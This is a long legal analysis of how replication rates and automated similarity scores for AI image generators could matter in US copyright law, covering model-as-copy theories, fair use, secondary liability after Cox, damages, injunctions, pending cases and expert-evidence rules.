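The program treats a pair as infringing if its score exceeds a threshold, $\tau$, for which Yin and colleagues give no value. Any value would depend on $\beta$, because weak similarities add up across patches. If the plaintiff's picture has 256 patches, each with a similarity of 0.2, then $S$ is about 0.75 with $\beta=10$ and about 0.31 with $\beta=50$.

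### Who decided the right answers

The table shows how the researchers tested each method.

| Method | Threshold | Who labelled the examples | Number tested | Result | Compared with court decisions or juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Left to the courts | The courts, through their rulings | 6 cases | Agreed with all 6 | Court decisions, by hand |
| RLCP | None | Nobody | 10 paintings, compared with one another | Identical pictures scored highest | No |
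| CopyJudge, ICDiff pairs | Best F1; value not given | Ten trained labellers | 4,000 pairs | 75.7% accuracy, F1 51.0% | No |
| CopyJudge, characters | Best F1; value not given | The researchers | 60 pictures | 91.7% accuracy, F1 90.9% | No |
| CopyJudge, artworks | Best F1; value not given | The researchers | 60 pictures | 93.3% accuracy, F1 92.9% | No |
| AMCR, ICDiff pairs | Value not given | Ten trained labellers | 4,000 pairs | 73.5% accuracy, F1 57.4% | No |
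| AMCR, LAION images | Value not given | Not stated | Not stated | 59.3% accuracy, F1 68.2% | No |

The main test for both CopyJudge and AMCR uses ratings that Wang and colleagues collected for ICDiff, with the top two levels relabelled as infringement. Wang and colleagues had expressly set aside the question of infringement. Their labellers voted on only about 15% of the pairs, and a single labeller decided each of the other ratings.

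Accuracy makes these programs look better than they are. About three quarters of the ICDiff pairs have a rating below 4, so a program that always answered "not infringing" would be right about 75% of the time. CopyJudge was only slightly more accurate than that, and AMCR was slightly less accurate. F1 is more informative because always answering "not infringing" would score zero. CopyJudge's accuracy and F1 together imply that it found only about half of the pairs labelled as infringing, and that about half of the pairs it flagged were flagged wrongly.

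Liu and colleagues also tested the RLCP score. On the characters and the artworks, it had an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%, the same scores a program would get by calling every picture infringing.

CopyJudge did far better on those two sets, but most of the "infringing" labels for the artworks are wrong in law. Liu and colleagues picked ten famous works and chose three "infringing" and three "non-infringing" generated pictures for each. At least eight of the ten works are in the public domain, including the *Mona Lisa*, *The Birth of Venus* and *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Anyone may copy those, so at least 24 of the 30 pictures labelled as infringing were lawful. A program that applied copyright law correctly could agree with at most 36 of the 60 labels, but CopyJudge agreed with 56. Its filtration stage is supposed to remove public-domain material, so the high score suggests that filtration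 failed.

CopyJudge gave the equivalent of a 2 to two pictures of the same person that the labellers had given the top rating of 5, because one was a formal portrait and the other showed a relaxed pose, with different clothes and composition. Liu and colleagues list this as a failure, but the Ninth Circuit reasoned in much the same way in *Rentmeester*.

AMCR's results on LAION images have a more basic problem. Yin and colleagues report an accuracy of 30.7% and an F1 of 57.3% for the pixel-distance method they use as a comparison. Those figures can't both be right, because F1 can be at most about 47% when accuracy is 30.7%.

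*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested models of this kind on 1,000 generated pictures, 200 for each of five characters. About half of the pictures only resembled the character in some respects. Without examples to guide it, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 flagged every picture labelled as infringing on Spider-Man, but 58% of its flags were wrong. Another model, when asked to justify false alarms, cited single features such as a "web-slinging pose" or a moustache. The labels came from people who knew the characters, and the paper acknowledges that they don't capture the legal threshold. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well raise fewer false alarms.

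### Consistency, scale and filtering

A program with imperfect labels might still improve on an unexplained verdict. It can apply the same instructions to every pair of pictures, and its users can withhold information about how the defendant made his picture and how hard the plaintiff worked. Both facts changed people's ratings in the experiments by Balganesh and colleagues.

CopyJudge is only partly consistent in this sense. Its accuracy on the same 200 pairs varied by about two percentage points between runs. The models may also recognise a famous work and take its fame into account. In one example, CopyJudge's reasons for finding likely infringement included "the iconic nature of the original artwork", which is irrelevant to a comparison of protected expression.

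Scale is a clearer advantage. CopyJudge takes about 89 seconds per pair, so it could judge 4,000 pairs in just over four days, which no jury could do. It is far too slow to search a training set, since comparing one picture with 12 million images would take about 34 years. ICDiff's detector does this in under a tenth of a second. But researchers could use a fast detector to find matches and CopyJudge to sort them. CopyJudge would need about four hours to sort the 170 or so outputs behind the 1.88% rate for Stable Diffusion. If its judgments were reliable, the resulting rate would be much closer to what matters in copyright law.

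The best reason to build such a program is that it records which elements it filtered out as unprotected, whereas jurors rarely give reasons that anyone can check. An SSCD score comes with no reasons for a lawyer to dispute, but she can object that CopyJudge wrongly removed a camera angle or kept a public-domain costume.

However, CopyJudge treats filtration as a matter of describing pictures, when what should be filtered out often depends on facts that no picture contains. In *Sedlik*, the photographer arranged Miles Davis's hair and positioned his fingers. Someone looking only at the photograph couldn't tell whether these were the photographer's choices or Davis's own habits, whether an earlier photographer had used the same pose, or whether the copyright had expired. A court learns these facts from evidence. Scheffler and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving filtration to the court,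 but their method then automates much less of the work.

### One threshold for every work

CopyJudge and AMCR both compare their scores with a fixed threshold, although the law requires much more similarity when a work has only thin protection. Thorough filtration could help because it would leave little of a plain product photograph to compare, but it won't help while CopyJudge's models are still given the whole photograph.

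A single rating can also cover very different amounts of copying. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) introduces a measure of how much of one image reappears in another. In controlled tests, it averaged 0.51 when half of an image was a copy and 0.27 when a quarter was. Among pairs to which ICDiff's detector gave its highest rating, the measure ranged from 0.04 to 0.93. A legal threshold based on the rating would therefore treat pairs that share almost no visual material the same as pairs that share nearly all of it.

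Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, are more careful about what such tests can prove. Their program, PSALM, scores pairs of texts under EU law on features such as plot, character and narrative voice. They checked it on 50 pairs they designed to represent particular levels of similarity, and its scores were usually within 0.1 of the intended value. They treat this as evidence of "measurement stability, not of legal validity", and say that testing legal validity would require examples labelled by experts.

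Researchers could take examples of pictures from decided US cases. They would have to allow for the effects of procedure and for the chance that a language model had memorized the outcomes from opinions in its training data. The sample would also be small. If a program matched the courts' decisions in 80% of 50 cases, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points.

Mock jurors could judge new pairs instead, which would avoid remembered opinions. Their disagreements would limit how well any program could match them. If 70% of jurors think a pair is substantially similar, a program's yes-or-no answer can agree with at most 70% of them.

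## Where the frequency of copying could matter in law

A copyright owner needs to prove only one infringing copy to win her case. The Copyright Act gives her the exclusive right to reproduce her work "in copies", and the House committee behind the 1976 Act explained that the plural includes the singular. A company whose image generator has copied her photograph once can't defend itself by showing that the generator's other pictures are original.

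The frequency of copying may still matter to other questions in the same lawsuit. The court may have to decide whether the model itself is a copy of the plaintiff's photograph, whether fair use excuses the developer, whether the developer or the user is responsible for the generated picture, and what the plaintiff should receive if she wins. Each question requires a different measure of how often copying occurs, and the published replication rates rarely provide it.

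### Whether the model is itself a copy

Suppose the weights of Stable Diffusion contain a copy of a photograph. The developer made that copy during training and would be liable for it, unless a defence applied, even if no user ever generated the photograph. Anyone who downloaded the weights would make another copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that companies that release their weights would therefore face more liability than companies that keep them on their own servers, although a released model is no more harmful to the owner. (Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford and A. Feder Cooper a computer scientist at Yale.)

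The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed" and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate the work, directly or with a machine's help. A work is fixed if its embodiment is stable enough to allow this for more than a transitory period. A file of weights on a disk is stable enough, so the dispute is over whether it embodies the photograph. Its digital format doesn't rule that out. A book stored as ones and zeros is a copy, and Lemley and Cooper would say the same of a compressed image file that has lost some of the original's detail.

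The Act's wording doesn't settle the matter. Read literally, it covers only embodiments made "by or under the authority of the author", so no unauthorised copy could infringe. Courts have ignored this drafting mistake, and Lemley and Cooper expect them to rely on the law's purpose instead.

Cooper and James Grimmelmann had already argued in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that if a model can produce a near-exact copy of something it trained on, the model must contain that thing in some form. Getting the copy out is "a symptom of memorization in the model, not its cause". On this view, the chance of generating a copy only has to be too high for coincidence, so even a small chance can be enough. Cooper, Lemley and others measured how likely language models were to produce passages from books published after the models' training, which the models couldn't have memorized. The probabilities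 were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-16}$. A passage that appears once in a thousand attempts is at least ten trillion times as likely as any of these.

Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably set a higher bar and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. How easy that is can vary greatly between works in the same model. Given a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The model was also trained on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, but the same procedure never produced a near-copy of it. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the model contains a copy of *Harry Potter* in the legal sense, or something close enough, and that, as far as anyone can tell, it contains no copy of *Sandman Slim*.

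They find it harder to classify a work that appears only once in a thousand attempts. They reason that nobody would say the other 999 outputs were in the model beforehand, because a model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it seems odd to say that the one infringing output was. But each of the 999 might have had only a one in 100 million chance of appearing, which would make the memorized output 100,000 times as likely as any of them. They tentatively conclude that if a work takes thousands of attempts to extract, the model holds only the ingredients for it.

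### Counting attempts

This test gives frequency a direct legal role, but the frequency is that of one work, not the average over a training set. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of producing a copy, the chance of at least one copy in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues counted an image as recovered only if copies of it made up at least 2% of the pictures generated from its caption. At that minimum rate, someone who generates 50 pictures has about a 64% chance of getting a copy. At a rate of 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 pictures for a 95% chance. The 94 images that Carlini and colleagues recovered by pixel distance would therefore have a good chance of counting as copies under Lemley and Cooper's test, though Lemley and Cooper don't say how many attempts are too many.

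The calculation assumes that she already has the right prompt. Lemley and Cooper suggest comparing what a user must put in with what comes out. A file name is enough to retrieve a file, but a user can get *Hamlet* out of Microsoft Word only by typing it. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" works much like a file name. A long prompt that a researcher has optimised to reproduce one picture is closer to typing the play.

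The number of attempts also depends on the settings. A diffusion model normally produces the same picture whenever the prompt, starting noise and other settings are the same. A plaintiff could try a thousand samples of starting noise, find one that produces her photograph, and then reproduce it in court on every attempt. It isn't clear whether a judge should count one attempt or a thousand. Lemley and Cooper describe the same difficulty with text. Some methods of generating text search for the most likely sequence, so they can return a one-in-a-thousand passage every time if all the alternatives are even less likely.

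### Objections to treating models as copies

Adi Haviv, Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues reject this approach in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). They compare extraction to reconstructing what a person saw from a brain scan, where the brain signals carry information about the image but separate software has to build a recognisable picture. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no separate software, since the model under test generates the copy itself. Their answer is convincing for a three-word prompt. For a longer prompt, the researcher has to show that the expression didn't come from the prompt, which Lemley and Cooper say careful extraction studies are designed to do.

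The legal scholar Oren Bracha objects for a different reason. He argues that copyright should not cover copies that communicate nothing to anyone. Lemley and Cooper are sympathetic and would like Congress or the courts to limit the law to copies that reach people. But they don't think current law has that limit, because courts have protected works that nobody was meant to read, such as private letters, and the same definition of "fixed" applies to works and to infringing copies.

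Lemley and Cooper's own test has a weakness too. They insist that, as a technical matter, memorized material is in the weights whether or not anyone manages to extract it, so it is hard to see why difficulty of extraction should mean there is no copy in law. A film on a scratched disc that plays one time in a thousand is still on the disc. They could reply that the disc holds the film in its proper order, while a model has to assemble the work afresh. Even so, under their test a model could become an infringing copy because researchers had found a better way to extract works from it, although nobody had changed the weights. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer depends on the state of research and call the result unsatisfying. Lemley also discloses that he used to represent defendants in several of the cases he discusses, including *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

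One suggestion is that a court might treat a copy that is hard to extract as *de minimis*, since judges already consider how visible a copied work is. This argument would be difficult to make in the Ninth Circuit, where most of the image cases are, because that court held in *Bell* that a complete copy can't be *de minimis*. It is more promising for a model that has memorized only a small part of a work.

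No US court has decided whether a model contains copies of works it memorized. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is an adaptation of everything it trained on. Judge Vince Chhabria called that claim "nonsensical". In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed the artists in *Andersen* to pursue a claim that Stable Diffusion contains their works in mathematical form, but he ruled only that the claim was plausible.

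European courts have disagreed about whether AI models contain copies of protected works. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, and Getty has appealed to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The same month, the Munich Regional Court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that it could reproduce. That decision is also under appeal.

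### Fair use and what reaches the public

A developer whose model contains copies can still argue fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Two federal judges in San Francisco applied these factors to language models in June 2025, and both considered what the models could output.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models was fair use, even though he assumed they had memorized the plaintiffs' books almost word for word. The plaintiffs had not alleged that any infringing text reached users, and Anthropic had put software between the models and the public to prevent that. Alsup wrote that it would have been a different case if the outputs had been infringing.

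In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data, and found that it would not produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Judge Chhabria concluded that nobody could use Llama to read the books instead of buying them. He ruled for Meta, but stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of other harm to their market.

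J. K. Rowling would have had very different evidence for *Harry Potter* from the same family of models. This is another reason to measure each plaintiff's work separately. An average across all the books in the training data would have overstated the risk to Kadrey and greatly understated the risk to Rowling.

In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit considered Google's scans of whole books, from which it showed the public only short snippets in response to searches. The plaintiffs' researchers had spent weeks collecting as many snippets as they could and had recovered at most 16% of a book, in scattered pieces. The judges thought this was too little of the book, and took too much effort to collect, to replace it. The 16% is the share of one work that a determined person could recover, not the share of outputs that contain copying. A comparable test for images would measure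 how much of the plaintiff's photograph a user could recover, and with how much effort.

Deliberate extraction differs from regurgitation, Lemley and Cooper's term for when an ordinary user receives a copy without asking for it. Effects on the market depend on ordinary use, which includes use by people who want a copy and know how to get one. Researchers have rarely studied how often language models regurgitate. For pictures, the closest published figure is the 1.2% match rate that Somepalli and colleagues obtained from users' prompts, but it doesn't show how the matches were distributed among the copied works. Suppose a service makes 100 million pictures a year and 10,000 of them are close copies. If all 10,000 are copies of one poster, its owner may have lost a good part of her market, but if each is a copy of a different photographer's work, no photographer has lost more than one sale.

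In its May 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office thought that the amount taken should count less against a developer who has effective safeguards against infringing outputs, and that training a model to produce outputs substantially similar to the originals was unlikely to be transformative. It also suggested that large numbers of competing pictures could harm the market even if none of them infringed. If courts accept this theory of "market dilution", a replication rate of zero would not protect a developer, because a photographer can lose work to pictures that don't resemble hers. Chhabria was receptive to the theory in *Kadrey*, but Lemley and Cooper consider it contrary to precedent.

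No appeals court has yet ruled on fair use for an image generator. In September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence from a company that trained a legal research tool on a rival's material, but the judges stressed that it was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The image companies Midjourney and Runway have supported OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use in lawsuits brought by authors and news publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026).

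Midjourney's fair use defence relies partly on industry practice. It argues that if the studios suing it also train AI on other people's works, that is "powerful evidence" that the industry regards such training as fair use (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). In June 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI but refused Midjourney's broader requests (Atkins, 2026, *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*). Midjourney asked for a review of that ruling.

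### Who makes the generated copy

To hold a developer directly liable for an output, the plaintiff must show that the developer, and not only the user, made the copy. Courts call this the volitional conduct requirement. In *Cartoon Network* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on machines at its premises, and the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. The Ninth Circuit took a similar approach in 2019 to photographs on the property website Zillow. The plaintiff had to show that Zillow had selected the photographs, instigated the copying, or controlled it beyond running the website.

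An image generator doesn't fit neatly into these cases. The user presses the button but supplies only words, and the expression in the picture comes from a model that the developer trained on images it selected. In a 2014 dissent about the television service Aereo, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished copy shops from video-on-demand services. A copy shop's customers bring their own material to copy, so the shop is not the copier. A video-on-demand service also responds automatically to its customers, but it has chosen the films.

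In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal call Midjourney's service a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. They allege that Midjourney controls what goes into the service and uses pictures of the characters in its own marketing. Midjourney would clearly be responsible for pictures it chose for advertisements, but whether it is responsible for pictures that subscribers request is still an open question.

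Frequency could help a court here if researchers reported separate rates for prompts that name a protected character or work and for more general prompts, which an overall rate combines. A subscriber who types "Darth Vader" has chosen the character, but one who types "videogame, plumber" and receives Mario has not. The same is true of a subscriber who asks for a flower made of fire and receives a near-copy of an artist's orchids. If a model often returns protected works in response to general prompts, the developer can hardly argue that its users selected them.

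Volition could also matter for copies inside the model. According to Lemley and Cooper, a court might hold that a developer didn't make those copies voluntarily, because nobody decided to keep them. But developers choose how many duplicates to leave in the training data, and they have known for years that duplicates increase memorization.

### Secondary liability after Cox

If the user made the copy, a plaintiff suing the developer has to hold it responsible for what the user did. The Supreme Court made this harder in March 2026 with *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, a broadband provider, over its subscribers' file-sharing, as Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) explains. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company that provides a service is liable for contributory infringement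 only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. The plaintiff can prove this by showing that the company encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing that some customers infringe and continuing to serve them is not enough.

Before this decision, a high replication rate could have helped show that a developer knew what its users were doing, but such knowledge now counts for much less. A rate could still be evidence that a service is tailored to infringement, which depends on whether the service has substantial lawful uses. Supreme Court justices have argued about a percentage in that context before.

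In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a statistician working for the film and record companies estimated that about 90% of the files on a file-sharing network were infringing. The Court ruled against Grokster for encouraging infringement, so it didn't have to decide whether the remaining 10% amounted to substantial lawful use. Three justices thought it did, comparing it with the roughly 9% of home recording that copyright owners had authorised when the Court approved the sale of video recorders in 1984. Three others were not persuaded that the network had substantial lawful uses.

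On either view, the published rates for Stable Diffusion would help its developers. If 1.2% or 1.88% of outputs are copies, over 98% are not. Even the 20% rate that Wang and colleagues reported for Midjourney, using a much looser definition of copying, would mean that 80% of outputs are not copies.

But a plaintiff may be able to have the infringing share measured over only part of a product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* describes a case against the chipmaker NVIDIA, which argued that its software for building AI models was a general-purpose tool, like Cox's internet service. The judge focused on particular scripts in the software, which allegedly downloaded a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books, and refused to dismiss the claim. Someone suing an image company could similarly ask a court to look only at a feature that promotes pictures of famous characters.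 The share of infringing pictures from that feature might be close to 100%, even if the share for the whole service were 1%.

Other defendants have already used *Cox* successfully. In August 2026 Judge Sidney Stein refused to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory claims against Microsoft (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). In a case against Meta over song recordings, a judge dismissed a separate claim for inducing infringement, reasoning that after *Cox*, inducement is only a way to prove intent in a contributory claim (Loeb & Loeb, *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v Meta Platforms Inc et al*, 2026).

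Midjourney asked for judgment on the studios' contributory claim in July 2026. It argued that the studios had not alleged the "affirmative encouragement" that inducement requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that *Cox* does not rule out claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors. If Midjourney wins, the studios would keep their direct claim, so the dispute over who makes the copy would matter more.

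A plaintiff can also allege vicarious infringement, which doesn't require intent. She has to show that the developer could supervise the user's conduct and had a direct financial interest in the infringement. On the first point, the studios say that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity, so it could block their characters too. On the second, they say that it earned $300 million in a year from its service. The share of subscribers who join for pictures of famous characters would be better evidence of financial interest than the share of outputs that copy something.

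### Damages for each work

A defendant normally pays one award of statutory damages for each work infringed, however many times it copied that work. An owner who registered her work in time can choose this award, which the court or jury sets, instead of proving her losses. It ranges from $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

If a developer were liable for one copy of each of 94 registered photographs, the number of images that Carlini and colleagues recovered by pixel distance, statutory damages would total between $70,500 and $2.82 million, or up to $14.1 million for wilful infringement. If the developer were instead liable for 47,000 copies of one photograph, the award would be between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. A count of different works is therefore far more useful than a count of outputs for estimating statutory damages.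 The 1.88% and 1.2% figures are based on outputs, so they can't be used to work out how many awards a developer might owe.

Total statutory damages can be very large when many works are infringed. In 2019 a jury awarded record companies $1 billion against Cox for 10,017 works, or about $99,830 per work, though an appeals court threw out that award before the case reached the Supreme Court. If an image model trained on billions of pictures reproduced even a tiny fraction of them, its developer could owe a very large sum.

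The number of copies can affect damages. A jury can consider the scale of the infringement when choosing an award within the statutory range. An owner who registered too late can recover only her actual losses and the defendant's profits from the infringement, which may well depend on the number of copies. If a licence for her photograph costs $50, three copies might represent $150 in lost fees, and 3,000 copies $150,000.

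### Injunctions and the chance of another copy

The likelihood of another copy matters most for injunctions, because an injunction governs future conduct. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff cannot expect an injunction just because she has won. She must also show that she would suffer harm that money could not repair, and the judge must weigh the hardship to both sides and the public interest.

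The expected number of new copies of her work is

$$\lambda = N\,p_w$$

where $N$ is the number of pictures the service generates in a given period and $p_w$ is the chance that any one of them copies her work $w$. Suppose the service makes ten million pictures a day and one in a billion reproduces her photograph. It will produce a new copy about every 100 days, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 97%. Nobody would find a rate of one in a billion by testing 9,000 or even 100,000 prompts. A service with a much higher overall replication rate might never copy her work at all.

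A developer can reduce this probability without retraining the model. The studios say that Midjourney could reject prompts that ask for their characters and screen pictures before users see them, and a judge could order it to do so. If the developer has already blocked the prompts at issue, the judge may see less need for an order, but would still want to know how easily users could get around the block. In the London case, Getty dropped its claims about outputs during the trial, after Stability AI had blocked the prompts Getty complained of.

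The overall rate is more relevant if the plaintiff wants the court to destroy the model. The Copyright Act lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for this in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons not to destroy models, but they also warn that removing one work from an existing model is very difficult, perhaps impossible, and can damage the model's other abilities. When a judge weighs the hardship to the developer and its customers, it would matter that nearly all of the model's outputs are lawful.

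### The image cases so far

Most early lawsuits against AI developers focused on training. Disney and Universal centred their June 2025 complaint against Midjourney on outputs. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes this as a new approach. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney that September, and the court combined the two cases in November, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

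The studios' evidence of similarity consists of prompts asking for Darth Vader or the Minions in a particular setting, and the recognisable pictures of the characters that Midjourney produced. Copyright can protect the characters themselves, so the studios don't need to match a picture to a particular film frame. They also don't need a replication rate, because a few clear examples for each character could prove infringement if the court holds Midjourney responsible for them. The experts who can now search Midjourney's training data may be able to trace some outputs to specific images, but that would mainly strengthen the evidence of copying in fact.

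The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art website DeviantArt. McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff's *Andersen v. Stability AI* describes their claims as covering both the use of their works in training and the "near-identical copies" that the models produce in response to prompts. The artists also cited academic research showing that image generators can sometimes reproduce training images. This research helped make their allegations plausible, but at the pleading stage they didn't have to prove how often such reproduction happens.

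Frequency could matter more when the artists ask Orrick to let them represent a whole class. They will have to show that the questions they share with other artists outweigh the questions specific to each. Whether a developer may train on pictures without permission is much the same question for every artist, but if the model has memorized only a few pictures, someone would have to test each work separately to find out whether the model reproduces it. That testing is expensive. Lemley and Cooper report that Cooper and others spent more than a year of computing time testing about 0.1% of the books in one collection of roughly 200,000. A low rate would be a reason for the artists to base their class claims on training and leave claims about outputs to individual owners.

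Getty also sued Stability AI in the United States, filing in Delaware in 2023 over more than 12 million photographs and moving the dispute to a federal court in California in 2025. Its evidence includes one of its photographs beside a generated picture of two footballers that has a distorted Getty Images watermark. The watermark is strong evidence that Stability AI trained the model on Getty's photographs, but it doesn't prove that the picture took protected expression from the photograph beside it. A court would have to compare the players' positions, the angle and the framing, and ignore that both pictures show a football match.

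Evox Productions, which specialises in photographs of cars, has sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports an allegation that they trained on at least 100,000 of its photographs, but doesn't mention any similar outputs. If Evox sued over outputs, it might have to show very close copying, because a court could give catalogue photographs of cars the same thin protection as the vodka bottle photographs in *Ets-Hokin*.

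| Case | Similarity evidence put forward | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney | Prompts and the recognisable characters they produced | Exchange of evidence; motion on the contributory claim pending in October 2026 |
| *Andersen v. Stability AI* | Outputs said to be near-identical copies; research on memorization | Expert reports due from December 2026; hearing in September 2027 |
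| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (US) | A generated picture with a distorted watermark, beside a Getty photograph | No merits ruling found |
| *Evox v. Stability AI* | None reported; the allegation concerns training on 100,000 photographs | No merits ruling found |

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a picture from an image generator infringes a copyright, or to have relied on a replication rate for any purpose. *Andersen* may be the first image-generator case to test such rates. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the opening expert reports are due on December 8, 2026. Orrick will hear arguments on September 29, 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action and whether either side should win without a trial. He has set no trial date, and he told the parties that he doesn't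 expect to allow more delays.

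## Which measurement a court could use

If the experts in *Andersen* rely on a replication rate, Judge Orrick will have to decide whether either he or a jury may consider it. Parties normally present similarity measurements through expert opinions, which judges screen before jurors hear them.

### Getting a number admitted

The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) requires the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury, her testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, her methods are reliable, and she has applied them reliably to the case.

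The screening goes back to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), in which the Supreme Court suggested that a judge might ask whether anyone has tested a scientific method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. The judge must find that the expert's method is reliable, but doesn't have to find that the expert is right.

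An SSCD score would do well on some of these questions. Pizzi and colleagues tested and published the method, and many researchers use it. Its error rate is harder to state, because it often misses the redrawn copies that diffusion models make. Researchers also disagree about how high a score should count as a copy.

The bigger difficulty is that an expert who can reliably show that two pictures score 0.62 may still have no reliable way to infer substantial similarity from that score. Judges may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the drafting committee's reporter, reports that overstatement was also a concern when the rule last changed. An expert who testified that 1.88% of Stable Diffusion's outputs infringe would be overstating the finding by Somepalli and colleagues that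 1.88% scored above 0.5.

In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2025), used a program that analyses whether two works are substantially similar as an example of machine evidence that must be shown to be reliable. Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on such a program, but it doesn't clearly cover a technician who runs the program, prints the answer and can't explain it. The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to cover that situation.

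Any version of the new rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) said the committee had revised the draft and wanted to study it further. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, as Lawyers for Civil Justice notes in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

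A judge could still use the draft as a checklist and ask whether anyone had validated the program in circumstances similar to the case, whether others could reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators had access to it. Anyone can download SSCD and repeat a calculation. CopyJudge relies on GPT-4o, which OpenAI can change or withdraw, so the opposing party might not be able to repeat the test a year later.

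### What experts may compare

Since *Arnstein v. Porter*, courts have let experts testify more freely about whether the defendant copied than about whether the copying was unlawful. According to GW Law's commentary on the case, Judge Clark, who dissented, thought experts should also help the court decide how much of the plaintiff's song was protected by copyright.

The Ninth Circuit's extrinsic test is closer to Clark's view. It is also the only half of that court's test that matters at summary judgment, as JD Supra's *Top Gun and all that jazz* explains, so a measurement has a good chance of affecting the result there. But the expert has to filter out what copyright doesn't protect. The Yonay family's literary expert, Henry Bean, did not, and the trial judge found his opinions "unhelpful and inadmissible", according to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment for Paramount in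 Top Gun* (2026). The judge did consider testimony from the studio's expert, Andrew Craig, a former Top Gun instructor who could say which parts of the article were factual. Miller upheld both decisions.

A similarity score for two whole pictures has the same defect as Bean's analysis, because it counts everything the pictures share, protected or not. Craig's testimony suggests a better use for the same software. An expert could search LAION for earlier pictures with a particular pose, camera angle or prop. Thousands of matches would be evidence that the element was stock, while if there were none, the photographer could argue that the choice was her own.

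Experts have no role in the intrinsic test. In *Antonick v. Electronic Arts* (2016), the programmer of an early *John Madden Football* game claimed that Electronic Arts had copied his source code in later versions. His expert described the similarities and the jury found for him, but nobody had put the source code in evidence. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Electronic Arts because the jurors could not compare the works, and expert testimony could not replace that comparison. Jurors who were given only a similarity score of 0.9 for two pictures could not compare the pictures either.

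A score might still influence the intrinsic test indirectly. The same jury usually applies both tests, and a juror who has heard that two pictures are "93% similar" may find it hard to disregard the number. The judge could exclude the score for that reason, or tell jurors what it does and doesn't measure.

### Notes, lines of code and chat logs

Music experts gave juries similarity counts long before image generators existed. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), Ronald Selle claimed that the Bee Gees had taken "How Deep Is Your Love" from his song "Let It End". His expert testified that in the first eight bars, 24 of Selle's 34 notes matched the Bee Gees' notes in pitch and position. The jury found for Selle, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Seventh Circuit agreed, because Selle had almost no evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard his song. The appeals judges also wanted evidence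 of how complex or unusual the matching passages were. A match of 24 notes in 34 is weak evidence of copying without data on how often unrelated pop songs match as closely.

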